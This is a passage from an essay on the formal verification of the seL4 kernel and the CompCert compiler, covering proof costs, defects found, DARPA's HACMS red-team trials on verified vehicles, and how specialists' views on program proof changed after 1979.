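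Interrupts were a harder problem. If one can arrive in the middle of any kernel operation, a verifier has to show at every point that handling it won't disturb half-finished work. Switching interrupts off inside the kernel solves this, but then an urgent signal may have to wait too long. The seL4 kernel keeps interrupts off and checks for a waiting one only at a few chosen points in its longest operations. When it finds one, it abandons the operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation from the beginning, so the verifiers don't have to reason about resuming in the middle. Deleting an object can take arbitrarily long, so the kernel stores its progress in the last capability to the object and continues from there after an interrupt.

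The team also moved decisions about how to divide memory out of the kernel and into authorised programs, so the proof only has to show that the kernel carries out those decisions correctly. Programmers had to avoid some features of C, including `goto` and pointers to local variables. The team wrote a tool that generates C code for packing several values into one word of memory, along with a proof that the code is correct. This code was smaller and faster than what GCC produced for the same job.

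On the team's test board, sending a message one way took 224 processor cycles in seL4. A commercial L4 kernel took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. The seL4 figure came from an optimised path that the team had not yet verified in 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a proof that this path behaves exactly like the ordinary one.

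All this evidence comes from a kernel that its designers could shape for proof. It is still an open question how hard it would have been to verify an existing kernel that was not designed for proof.

### The figures from 2009

On 29 July 2009 the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a statement that still lacks a proof. The date comes from seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, written by the organisation that now looks after the kernel. At that point seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The other 1,200 lines start the kernel when the machine boots, and neither they nor the assembly code had a proof. Klein and colleagues divided the effort as follows:

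| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | about 2 person-years |
| C code | about 2 months |
| Abstract specification | about 4 months |
| Setting up the translation from Haskell to Isabelle/HOL | 3 months |
| Proof tools, libraries and formal models of languages | about 9 person-years |
| Refinement proof, abstract to executable specification | 8 person-years |
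| Refinement proof, executable specification to C | under 3 person-years |

These items add up to about 23 person-years, slightly below the 25 that Trustworthy Systems gives for the whole project. Proving the C code took relatively little effort because the executable specification was so detailed that most of the hard reasoning had been done at that level. The prototype and the C code together took 2.2 person-years, whereas a standard cost model predicted 4 for a conventional kernel of this size. The team expected a similar new kernel to take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof.

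The seL4 team also compared its costs with those of security certification, but this comparison is less reliable. The 2009 paper cites a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high certification level, which would come to $87 million for seL4. The group's statistics page gives the same rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. At the lower figure, certification would cost about $350,000 per person-year the team spent, so the proof was not obviously much cheaper.

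The team found 160 defects in the C code. Student projects and work on moving the kernel to another processor uncovered 16 of them before the C proof had properly started, and the verifiers found the other 144. The C code had not been through a full commercial testing programme, so these figures are not a fair comparison of testing and proof. But many of the 144 were typing errors, misread specifications or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but a line of C compared it with zero. Such errors could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. Typing errors were also surprisingly common in the executable specification, which the team had tested fairly well. Richard Hill wrote in 1979 that adequate testing finds the ordinary bugs, and seL4 is some evidence against that claim.

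The record partly supports his other claim, that the expensive errors are in specifications. Proving that the executable specification refined the abstract one led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user-supplied input. The verifiers could find these mistakes because they were comparing two specifications, so a mistake in both would have gone unnoticed.

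Changes to the kernel took a lot of work to re-verify when they affected many invariants. Small optimisations took little. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But a new kind of single-use capability for replying to messages, which changed less than 5 percent of the code, took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort, even though most of the proof still held.

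### What the theorem took for granted

The 2009 theorem assumed that several things were right:

- the GCC compiler, and the team's formal model of C
- the 600 lines of assembly code, which among other things save and restore registers when the processor changes threads
- the 1,200 lines of boot code
- the processor, and the kernel's handling of its caches, which keep copies of recently used memory

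The team tested the cache operations instead of proving them correct. It also relied on an informal argument, backed by some proved invariants, that the kernel's view of its own memory is consistent. The team made these choices because its effort was limited, and it thought most of the gaps could be closed later.

An assumption in a proof can hide a fault for years. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* notes (July 2026) described a critical fault on 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel crashed if a program with the right capabilities requested a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had the fault, including verified configurations, because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct.

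Users also have to trust the abstract specification, which runs to 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL. The C code is about three times as long in the same notation, and it uses pointers where the specification uses simpler objects such as sets and trees. Still, the specification saves readers less work than CompCert's does. A reader can't easily tell from 4,900 lines whether the kernel protects one program's data from another.

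### Later proofs

The team then proved that seL4 enforces two security properties. A proof published in 2011 established integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without authorisation. Another, published in 2013, established confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn information without authorisation. Both build on the original proof and, according to Klein and colleagues, took much less effort.

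Confidentiality needed more care than integrity because it can hold for an abstract description of a system but fail for a more detailed one. For instance, if the abstract description lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread, a more detailed version could choose according to a secret, and another program could learn the secret from the order in which threads run. For this reason, the theorem holds only between the security domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains. Integrity also depends on how people configure the system, since a program with permission to write to another's memory can do so. The team therefore proved the correctness of a tool that configures the system from a description of who may access what.

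Another 2013 proof removed the compiler from the trusted computing base. GCC is huge and probably has bugs, and as Heiser (2026) points out, it may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. The team used translation validation, as Leroy had for register allocation. An automatic tool proves that the machine code refines the formal meaning of the C source. The result depends on several provers, so it isn't a single theorem checked by Isabelle. In 2014 it also didn't work at every one of GCC's higher optimisation levels.

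By then the specifications and proofs had grown to 480,000 lines, and by 2022, according to Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, to more than a million. Much of the later work went into other processors. The slides for Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, date functional correctness on 64-bit x86 to 2018, on RISC-V to 2020 and on 64-bit Arm to 2024. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the machine-code proof for RISC-V. Proofcraft, a company that leaders of the original verification founded, finished the *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announcement's subject, confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, in the second half of 2026. The table gives the position by autumn 2026:

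| Processor | Functional correctness of the C code | Machine code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

Each "yes" holds only for particular boards and settings. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of proofs for one board and only functional correctness for the other boards with finished proofs. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation counted 18 of its 32 configurations as verified. In 2026 Proofcraft proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a version of the kernel that lets critical and less critical real-time programs share a processor. Proofcraft is now moving that proof to 64-bit Arm with support from DARPA, the US defence research agency that earlier tried seL4 in vehicles.

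In 2011 the team calculated upper limits on how long each kernel operation can take, which real-time systems need. Sillitoe reports that the calculation became unusable around 2017 because it depended on a tool that nobody maintained, and he is redoing it for RISC-V.

No configuration has proofs for the boot code or for the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. The confidentiality proofs also leave out timing. A program's use of memory changes what is in the processor's caches, and another program can detect this by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) describes work still under way towards a proof that the kernel can prevent such leaks.

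## Did the verified systems hold up under testing and attack?

The proofs of CompCert and seL4 rest on assumptions, and finding out how often those assumptions fail in practice requires trying to break the finished systems. Compiler testers at the University of Utah tried to break CompCert, and professional hackers hired by DARPA attacked a small drone and a helicopter, both of which later ran seL4.

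### Random programs against eleven compilers

A compiler is hard to test because the tester has to know what each compiled program should do. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem by comparing compilers with each other. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the output. If two of the compiled versions print 17 and a third prints 12, the compiler that produced the third is probably wrong. This method, called differential testing, would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

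The comparison works only if each program has a single correct meaning, and many C programs don't. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and leaves 52 choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. Some compilers of the time treated x + 1 > x as always true, while also computing the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. A program containing such an expression could therefore print different results when compiled by two correct compilers, and the testers would wrongly report a bug.

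Csmith avoids this as it builds the program. At each point it picks at random from the constructs C allows there, with probabilities the team tuned by hand. It tracks which variables each pointer might point to and what each expression might read or change. If a new piece of code could do something undefined, Csmith throws it away and tries again. Where it can't tell in advance, it adds a check, such as a function that tests for overflow before adding two numbers. The finished program computes a checksum of its global variables and prints it.

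The team tested five open-source compilers, five commercial ones and CompCert. Over three years it reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. GCC's developers marked 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code, and the commercial ones did so within a few hours of testing. The team put its costs at less than $1,000 per bug. Some makers of safety-critical software switched off optimisation, but that would not have avoided all the bugs, since 4 of those in GCC and 19 of those in LLVM appeared even then.

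Most of the GCC bugs were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises the program in an internal form. The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimisation is allowed. For example, a compiler may shorten "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" if a is less than b, because the first condition then adds nothing. LLVM did this to "x = 0 or x < −3", although 0 is not less than −3. Its check compared the two numbers as unsigned, which turns −3 into about four billion, so 0 counted as smaller. The compiled program then gave the wrong answer when x was 0. Anyone trying to prove this optimisation correct would have to show that the two conditions agree whenever the check succeeds, and would get stuck on this case.

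### What the testers found in CompCert

The first wrong translation that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert involved the expression −1 <= (1 && x). In C, 1 && x is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned false. They traced this bug and five others like it to the front end, the early stages that had no proof. Leroy then extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types, partly in response to their reports.

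Two more bugs were in a part that the proof took for granted. When a function starts, it reserves space on the stack, and on PowerPC one instruction does this with an offset that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert generated an offset of −44,432, which doesn't fit. Its formal definition of PowerPC assembly set no limit on the offset, because the developers expected the assembler to reject offsets that were too large. The proof was therefore valid for a processor that accepts any offset. The assembler did reject the code, so nobody would have run a wrong program. The team also found a handful of crashes in CompCert, which the theorem doesn't exclude because it covers only programs that CompCert compiles successfully.

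Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, after about six CPU-years of testing (one CPU-year is one processor running for a year).

This is good evidence because the ten other compilers serve as a comparison group and Csmith was designed to find middle-end bugs. But at that time Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, so it could not find errors in how CompCert handled them.

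CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, and a simpler compiler has fewer places for bugs. But TCC, a small compiler that does not optimise beyond single statements, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM, which suggests that simplicity alone doesn't explain CompCert's result. TCC also had fewer users to report its bugs, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Testing can also make an ordinary compiler much more reliable. The team compiled and ran a million random programs with successive versions of GCC and LLVM. The rate of wrong translations was 0.0002 percent in LLVM 2.8, down from 0.03 percent in the version before, and by then the developers had fixed dozens of the bugs that Csmith had found. Someone compiling the kind of program Csmith generates would rarely have noticed a difference between LLVM 2.8 and CompCert. But LLVM reached that rate after its developers had repaired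 many faulty optimisations, whereas Csmith never found one in CompCert.

### Attackers with the source code

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to show that formal methods could make vehicles much harder to hack. DARPA funded it partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by three of its managers, describes the trials. In each one, a red team of professional penetration testers had six weeks with a vehicle, all of its source code and its design documents. The testers could attack only remotely, because DARPA was concentrating on attacks that one person could use against many vehicles at once. Physical access and attacks on the hardware were out of scope, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

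The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The attackers made a small commercial quadcopter ignore its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out. The other main aircraft was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, reports that in 2013 the attackers gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked.

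Researchers then had 16 months to rebuild the quadcopter. They gave it a slightly more powerful processor and split its single block of software into separate tasks. They rewrote much of the code, including flight control and communication with the ground, in Ivory, a new language whose programs cannot read or write memory they shouldn't. They also added a module that detects when an attacker floods the radio link with messages. The new software, about 80,000 lines long, did almost everything the old software did, but only about 80 percent of its GPS route-following.

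The researchers proved three properties of the rebuilt quadcopter:

- Its software is memory-safe, so an attacker can't exploit errors such as writing past the end of an array.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or that doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
- Every proper message that reaches it eventually takes effect at the motors. An attacker could still jam the radio so that no messages arrive.

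None of these three properties is functional correctness, so a quadcopter with all of them could still steer badly. The red team again had six weeks and full access to the code, and could not break in. A DARPA expert called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

seL4 was not part of this first result. The quadcopter ran simpler real-time operating systems, so the trial tested memory-safe code and authenticated messages. How much of the success was due to proof is hard to say. The red team's first break-in had worked because the original quadcopter obeyed commands from strangers, and ordinary, unproved code that checked who was sending the commands would have stopped that attack too.

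### Attackers already inside

In the second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter two computers, one to fly it and a mission computer to communicate with the ground. The mission computer ran seL4, which kept two partitions apart. One contained the critical code, and the other ran Linux with an unverified program that processed camera images. The researchers included the unverified program because builders of real vehicles can rarely replace all of their software. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way.

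This time the researchers also gave the red team root (full administrator) access to the Linux partition and asked them to break out of it. The attackers could run anything they wanted alongside the critical code. After six weeks they had neither left the partition nor disturbed the flight of either vehicle, and they had not broken in from outside. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. They destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

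In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a route near a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software attacked the mission computer, as did a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks disabled some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

### Which parts of the Little Bird were proved?

Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion, working in stages. They first moved the mission computer's existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who took over Linux would still control everything. They then divided the software among several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software in its virtual machine.

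The result combined very different levels of assurance. In the seL4 team's account, the parts of the mission computer compare as follows:

| Part | What supported it |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification |
| Access rights of each component | automatically generated proof that they match the intended design |
| Program that sets up these rights at start | proof about a model of the program, not yet about its code |
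| Code that passes messages between components | proof for one of several kinds of connection |
| Ground communication, cryptography and mission manager | written in Ivory, so memory-safe, but not proved to do the right thing |
| Network software | ordinary C, partly from existing libraries |
| Camera software | ordinary Linux, which the team expected to have weaknesses |

The proofs also had two gaps. When the team published the article, the Arm version of seL4 that uses the hardware's support for virtual machines had a proof of functional correctness, but the full set of security proofs covered only the version without it. The team also had no theorem about the whole system, and argued informally from the proved parts that only authorised commands could reach the flight computer.

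That argument is easier to follow than a proof about all the code would be. The network software can garble or drop packets, but it can't forge a command because it doesn't have the keys. An attacker who controls the camera software can send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives. The argument depends on the cryptography being correct, which the team assumed. A small amount of trusted code can protect a large system in this way if the property that matters depends mainly on which parts can communicate with each other. The approach wouldn't help show that the helicopter's navigation is accurate.

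### Proof or redesign?

The programme changed several things at once, and neither account describes a control that would separate their effects. A control would have run the same partitions and authenticated messages on a kernel without a proof, and had the same team attack it for the same six weeks. This control would have been expensive to build, but without it we can't tell whether such a kernel would also have survived.

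The second phase is stronger evidence about seL4 than the first is about proof in general. The attackers started with administrator rights inside one partition, so only the kernel, its configuration and a few narrow channels stood between them and the flight software. They failed, as the theorems predicted. But they had only six weeks, and a hostile government could keep trying for years. They could also try only some of the ways to misuse the kernel, while the proof covers all of them. However, they attacked the real hardware and configuration, which the proof only makes assumptions about. The seL4 team writes that it wanted the attack partly to expose assumptions and interface problems that it had overlooked.

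Both accounts come from people who had reason to want the programme to succeed, since Fisher and colleagues ran it and the seL4 team supplied the kernel. But the attackers were outsiders, and the baseline attacks show they were capable.

In the third phase of HACMS, the researchers added a geofence to the Little Bird. This monitor overrides the other software if the helicopter starts to leave a defined area. They proved the monitor correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. Fisher and colleagues explain that it guards against undiscovered software errors as well as attacks. It is the kind of precaution that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had feared verifiers would stop taking.

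### Where the remaining faults are

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, including IronFleet and Verdi. They found bugs in all three, some serious enough to crash servers or produce wrong results. Most occurred where proved code met unproved code and came from assumptions in the proofs that did not hold in practice.

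The seL4 crash on 32-bit Arm processors was also a fault of this kind, because the proof had assumed that the kernel's cache operations were correct.

Timing leaks, by contrast, can occur even if all the assumptions hold. seL4's list of known caveats gave an example in an edition from before the team finished the 64-bit Arm security proofs. The processor's floating-point unit, which handles calculations with fractions, has its own registers, and saving them takes time. When seL4 switched to another program, it left these registers as they were until some program needed them, which made most switches faster.

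The way the kernel switched the floating-point unit could also reveal information. Suppose program A does a floating-point calculation only if a secret bit is 1. Program B runs before and after A and times its own first floating-point operation. That operation takes longer if A used the unit, because the kernel then has to save A's registers and restore B's. B can therefore learn the bit without reading any of A's memory. The confidentiality theorem remains true because the specification doesn't cover timing. The developers had already proposed a change to how the kernel switches the unit.

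The known faults therefore lie in different places:

| Finding | Layer that failed |
|---|---|
| CompCert mistranslated some comparisons | front-end code without a proof |
| CompCert generated offsets too large for PowerPC | formal definition of the processor's instructions |
| Verified distributed systems crashed or gave wrong results | mostly the boundary between proved and unproved code |
| seL4 crashed on a cache operation | unproved hardware-handling code that the proof assumed correct |
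| seL4 could leak information through timing | none of the proved statements; the specification leaves time out |
| HACMS vehicles after the rebuild | none that the red team found |

None of these findings is an error in a proved step, which agrees with Klein's view that the remaining risks are outside the proofs. The evidence is strongest for CompCert, because testers could run millions of programs and compare the results with those of other compilers. It is weaker for the vehicles, which a few people attacked for a few weeks at a time.

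Different kinds of fault need different remedies. Developers can prove code that had no proof, as Leroy did with the conversions in CompCert's front end. They can test a formal definition of a processor against real processors, and because many projects need the same definition, they can share the work. Yang and colleagues concluded that verification complements testing but does not replace it, and that nobody yet understood well which tests a proof makes redundant. The table suggests that testers should start with the code and definitions next to the proof. Omissions such as timing are harder to find, because a kernel can pass every test against its specification and still leak information through delays that nobody thought to measure.

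## Whose opinions changed, and did these two projects change them?

CompCert and seL4 did well against testers and attackers, but those results don't show whose opinions the projects changed. To be sure that they changed someone's mind, we would need a record of what that person thought before and after, and why their opinion changed, and hardly anyone left one. Most of the evidence is single statements made after 2009, some about whether large proofs are possible and others about whether they are affordable or worth doing.

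### Two early verdicts

In 2009 Communications of the ACM, which had published the attack on verification thirty years before, printed Leroy's account of CompCert with an introductory *Technical Perspective* by Greg Morrisett, a programming languages researcher. Morrisett wrote that most computer scientists had dismissed program proof as unrealistic for forty years. He thought the main reason was perhaps economic, since the software industry of the 1980s and 1990s cared more about releasing products quickly than about correctness. If he was right, many doubters thought proof was not worth doing, whether or not it was possible.

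Morrisett accepted that Leroy had proved a useful compiler correct. He was more cautious about the effort involved, because the proof was so long that programmers could hardly change the code much without breaking it. But Leroy had written the proof largely by hand, and later researchers had found methods that might make such proofs up to ten times shorter. Morrisett also expected proof to become worthwhile for critical software. He wrote that "we are on the verge of a new engineering paradigm", in which machine-checked proofs would replace human audits in certification. This took longer than he suggested. CompCert did not bring avionics developers any certification credit until 2026.

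Morrisett doubted that other programs would be as easy to specify as a compiler. He thought that for an operating system or a web browser, people could at best write down some safety and security properties. In the same year, the seL4 team finished proving that a kernel matched a complete description of its behaviour. Morrisett was too cautious about kernels, but a kernel is only a small part of an operating system, and nobody has a comparable specification for a whole operating system.

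Yang and colleagues, who tested CompCert with random programs, had less reason to favour proof, since their own method competes with it as a way to make compilers reliable. They still concluded that CompCert's "apparent unbreakability" was a strong argument for developing optimisations inside a proof framework, and that this had "tangible benefits for compiler users". DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had said nobody had objective evidence that proof does any good. Yang and colleagues' conclusion addresses that point, but not whether the benefit justified the cost.

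### A funder says what persuaded it

DARPA is the clearest example of an organisation acting on the two results. Fisher and colleagues call the existence of seL4 and CompCert "crucial" to its decision to fund HACMS, the programme that rebuilt the drone and the helicopter. The two systems gave DARPA confidence that the programme had "some chance of succeeding", which was enough because DARPA exists to fund risky projects. Fisher and colleagues wrote this in 2017, after the programme had gone well, so they may have tidied up the reasons in hindsight. Still, they helped to run the programme, and they named the two projects even though they had several other explanations for the field's progress.

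Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the success of HACMS led to a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, a US defence law. The clause directs the Department of Defense to study formal languages and other tools of the kind that HACMS developed. An order to study these tools is much weaker than the requirement Fisher and colleagues had hoped for. They wanted military buyers to demand proofs of correctness, so that companies would learn to produce them and then use the same skills for insulin pumps and pacemakers.

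Recto (2020), a self-described lay observer, wrote in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses* that CompCert and seL4 showed the 1979 paper to have been "overly pessimistic" about whether verification was viable. He still thought it was right to doubt that success with toy programs carries over to real systems. He had only recently read the paper, so he probably had no earlier opinion to give up. Some of the change in opinion since 1979 may have come from newcomers who formed their views after the proofs existed, while older people kept theirs.

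### Richard Lipton, a sceptic whom readers asked

Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, is a good test of whether the projects could change a committed sceptic's mind. Readers of the blog he writes with Ken Regan have raised CompCert with him directly.

Lipton's first response after both teams had published was dismissive. It came in January 2010, just after Moshe Vardi, the editor of *Communications of the ACM*, had criticised the 1979 paper in an editorial. In *Why Do We Need Cyber-Security?*, Lipton (2010) wrote that he was puzzled why the United States needed a cybersecurity chief, "since according to Moshe Vardi, verification of computer systems works". He then printed DeMillo's reply to Vardi. Lipton's joke was about whether verification protects the computers people actually use, which one verified kernel couldn't show.

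In October 2019 the computer scientist Harry Lewis was planning to include the 1979 paper in a collection of classics he was editing, and a colleague objected that it showed "polemical overreach". Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, said he had mixed feelings about the paper but defended what he now called its point, that a mathematical proof should explain why something is true and help people to prove new things. Gauss, for example, published seven proofs of the same law about prime numbers, which would have been pointless if a proof only had to show that the law was true. Lipton asked his readers whether he and his co-authors had missed the point years ago, and whether formal verification would become effective in the near future. He mentioned neither CompCert nor seL4.

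Lipton had chosen the part of the 1979 argument that the two projects could not refute, since nobody claims that the proof of seL4 is a pleasure to read or leads to new mathematics. He left out the 1979 paper's claim that verifying any large, useful system was basically impossible.

A commenter signing as Paul D. brought up CompCert. He quoted the verdict of Yang and colleagues and wrote that, although it did not show the compiler or its specification to be correct, it clearly showed that formal verification contributes to software quality. Three days later, Lipton and Regan responded with a post, *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019). They quoted the verdict too, and their main concession was that it is "notable when formal verification makes a compiler more reliable". Most of the post, however, praised the random testing that had produced the evidence. It also cited Marcozzi and colleagues,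 who thought that the bugs such testing finds in mature compilers are often of questionable importance for ordinary software. If they are right, a proof that removes those bugs is less valuable.

Another commenter, gasche, listed verified compilers, operating systems and cryptographic software, and asked whether Lipton would now admit that the 1979 prediction had turned out wrong. Paul D. replied that CompCert's theorem allows the compiler to give up on a program, and that proof and testing would eventually compete on cost. gasche agreed about the competition and claimed only that, for large systems with reasonable specifications, a verified implementation was "technically, humanly and socially possible". He wrote that whether the industry wanted one was a fairly different question. In the thread, Lipton replied to a reader who had tested chip-design software, but not to gasche.

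Lipton was no warmer towards proof later. In *Edmund Clarke, 1945–2020* (Lipton, 2021), an obituary of one of the inventors of model checking, he praised that method, in which a program automatically searches a system's possible states for violations of a property. "Checking via a general tool is immensely more believable than any proof", he wrote. But the proofs of CompCert and seL4 also rely on general tools, Coq and Isabelle, which people use for many other proofs. Model checking's real advantage is that it needs much less human work.

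In June 2021 Lipton and DeMillo discussed the paper with Lewis in an online event. William Gasarch, a computer scientist who attended, described it on the blog Computational Complexity in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021). Nobody on the panel disagreed with the paper. Gasarch's notes record the view that computers were the only hope for proofs of correctness, but that the method had scaling problems. They also record that programs had grown from a hundred thousand lines to millions, so the lessons of 1979 were probably more relevant than before. That comparison is fair up to a point, because the programs on most people's computers have grown much faster than the programs people can prove correct.

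Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving*, again argued that correctness for real systems is "terribly complex" and that mathematical proof isn't suited to huge, complex statements. He called the paper's negative result "Proving Programs is Hard", which is milder than the impossibility claimed in 1979, and asked whether there should be some middle ground. He again mentioned neither project. His wording softened, and he accepted that proof had made one compiler more reliable, but he never said in these posts that a finished proof had changed his mind.

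One of Lipton's readers suggested why the two sides keep talking past each other. He wrote that the paper had missed the mark "mostly because the mark moved". In his view, researchers in formal methods, apart from a few die-hards, had stopped trying to prove software perfect and now tried to find more bugs for less money. CompCert and seL4 are the work of the die-hards, so Lipton could regard them as exceptions.

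The 1979 paper may also have helped make its own forecast come true. Computational Complexity reports that it reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Talia Ringer, a computer science professor who had written a 120-page survey of the verification of large systems, objected in the comments that many people had lost their jobs because of the paper and that its argument amounted to "this is currently hard, so we shouldn't work on it". Gasarch agreed that it might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. If so, the lack of large verified programs before 2005 was partly an effect of the belief that they were impossible, and a visible success could affect more than the next research budget by weakening the belief that had discouraged the work.

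### What a survey of specialists can show

Individual statements can't tell us how common a view is. A survey could, and Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, ran a large one. They drew up a list of 230 people who had played a big role in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They invited 170 of them and received 130 responses. The respondents included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. The first question was whether it is possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods:

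| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Definitely | 16.2% |
| Probably | 21.5% |
| Probably not | 33.1% |
| Definitely not | 29.2% |

More than a third of these specialists thought that designers could probably or definitely do without their field. Some of the spread in answers comes from the question's wording, because respondents with the same opinion could answer differently depending on whether they had simple or complex systems in mind.

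The survey can't show whether CompCert or seL4 changed anyone's view. The researchers chose people for their work in the field, so sceptics like Lipton were unlikely to be among them. They also defined formal methods broadly enough to include simple automatic checks as well as machine-checked proofs of whole programs. They cite a 1996 survey, but its 27 participants were a different, smaller group, so it doesn't provide a baseline for measuring change. In their own comments, eleven years after the seL4 proof, Garavel and colleagues saw clear potential in full mathematical proof but called its success stories "isolated".

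### Would opinion have moved anyway?

Tony Hoare, whose 1969 paper started much of the research on proving programs correct, is one of the few people who recorded several changes of mind. In the 1990s he concluded that "the world just does not suffer significantly" from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve. He thought the large failures of the time nearly always came from badly analysed requirements or poor management. He had come to think that proof mattered less than he had hoped, though not that it was impossible.

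By October 2009 Hoare was more optimistic. In *Retrospective* (Hoare 2009), he estimated that programs for finding proofs and counterexamples had become at least a thousand times more efficient since 1969. Including faster and cheaper computers, he put the total improvement at about a trillion times. He thought verification researchers now found it easier to use the tools than to do without them. He attributed industry's new interest to hackers, whose attacks sometimes shut down commercial activity worldwide at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. He had once expected a fatal accident to persuade managers to try proof, but when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers' first response was more testing.

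Hoare named neither CompCert nor seL4 in that article. Both results were new, so he may not have had time to absorb them, but the article shows that an influential person could become more hopeful about verification for other reasons.

Fisher and colleagues also credit faster processors, better automation and richer tools. They illustrate the gain in automation with SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment of true and false that makes a long formula true. Many questions about programs reduce to this kind of search. In 2011 researchers ran the winning solvers of the past decade on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 needed about 40 seconds. Since the machine was the same, the 25-fold gain came entirely from better algorithms.

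Some of these causes overlap with the two projects. Automation can't explain much of CompCert's success, because Leroy used so little of it. The richer tools came partly from the projects, since the seL4 team built many of its own. Faster processors helped verification work in general. Fisher and colleagues also credit the decision to write code and proof together instead of verifying existing programs. Leroy and the seL4 team both worked that way, so this was a lesson from the projects rather than a separate cause.

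Some researchers had also changed their minds before either project finished. In 2005 Tuch, Klein and Heiser named three other efforts to verify a kernel, VFiasco, Verisoft and Coyotos. The people behind these efforts did not need seL4 to convince them that verifying a kernel was worth attempting. Funders and engineers with no stake in verification would have been harder to convince, and one finished verification was much stronger evidence for them than four unfinished ones.

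If the other teams had been close behind, seL4 would have brought that evidence forward by only a year or two. In *10 Years seL4* (2019), on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser recalled estimating that someone else would produce a verified kernel within three to five years. He now thought he had "totally over-estimated the competition", and he called almost all the other verified kernels toys. The only one he accepted as suitable for real use was ProvenCore, a kernel from the French company Prove & Run with a narrower purpose and a much simpler protection model than seL4. Heiser was judging his own competitors, so his word "toys" deserves some suspicion, but he was also admitting that his forecast had been wrong.

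The long gap suggests that seL4 brought convincing evidence forward by at least several years, but also that the evidence persuaded fewer people to copy the project than Heiser had expected. In *seL4 in Australia*, published about ten years after the proof, the seL4 team claims that the kernel "triggered a wealth of projects on verifying systems code". Many such projects did follow, but we can't say how many seL4 triggered without knowing what their teams would otherwise have done.

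### Is proof worth its price?

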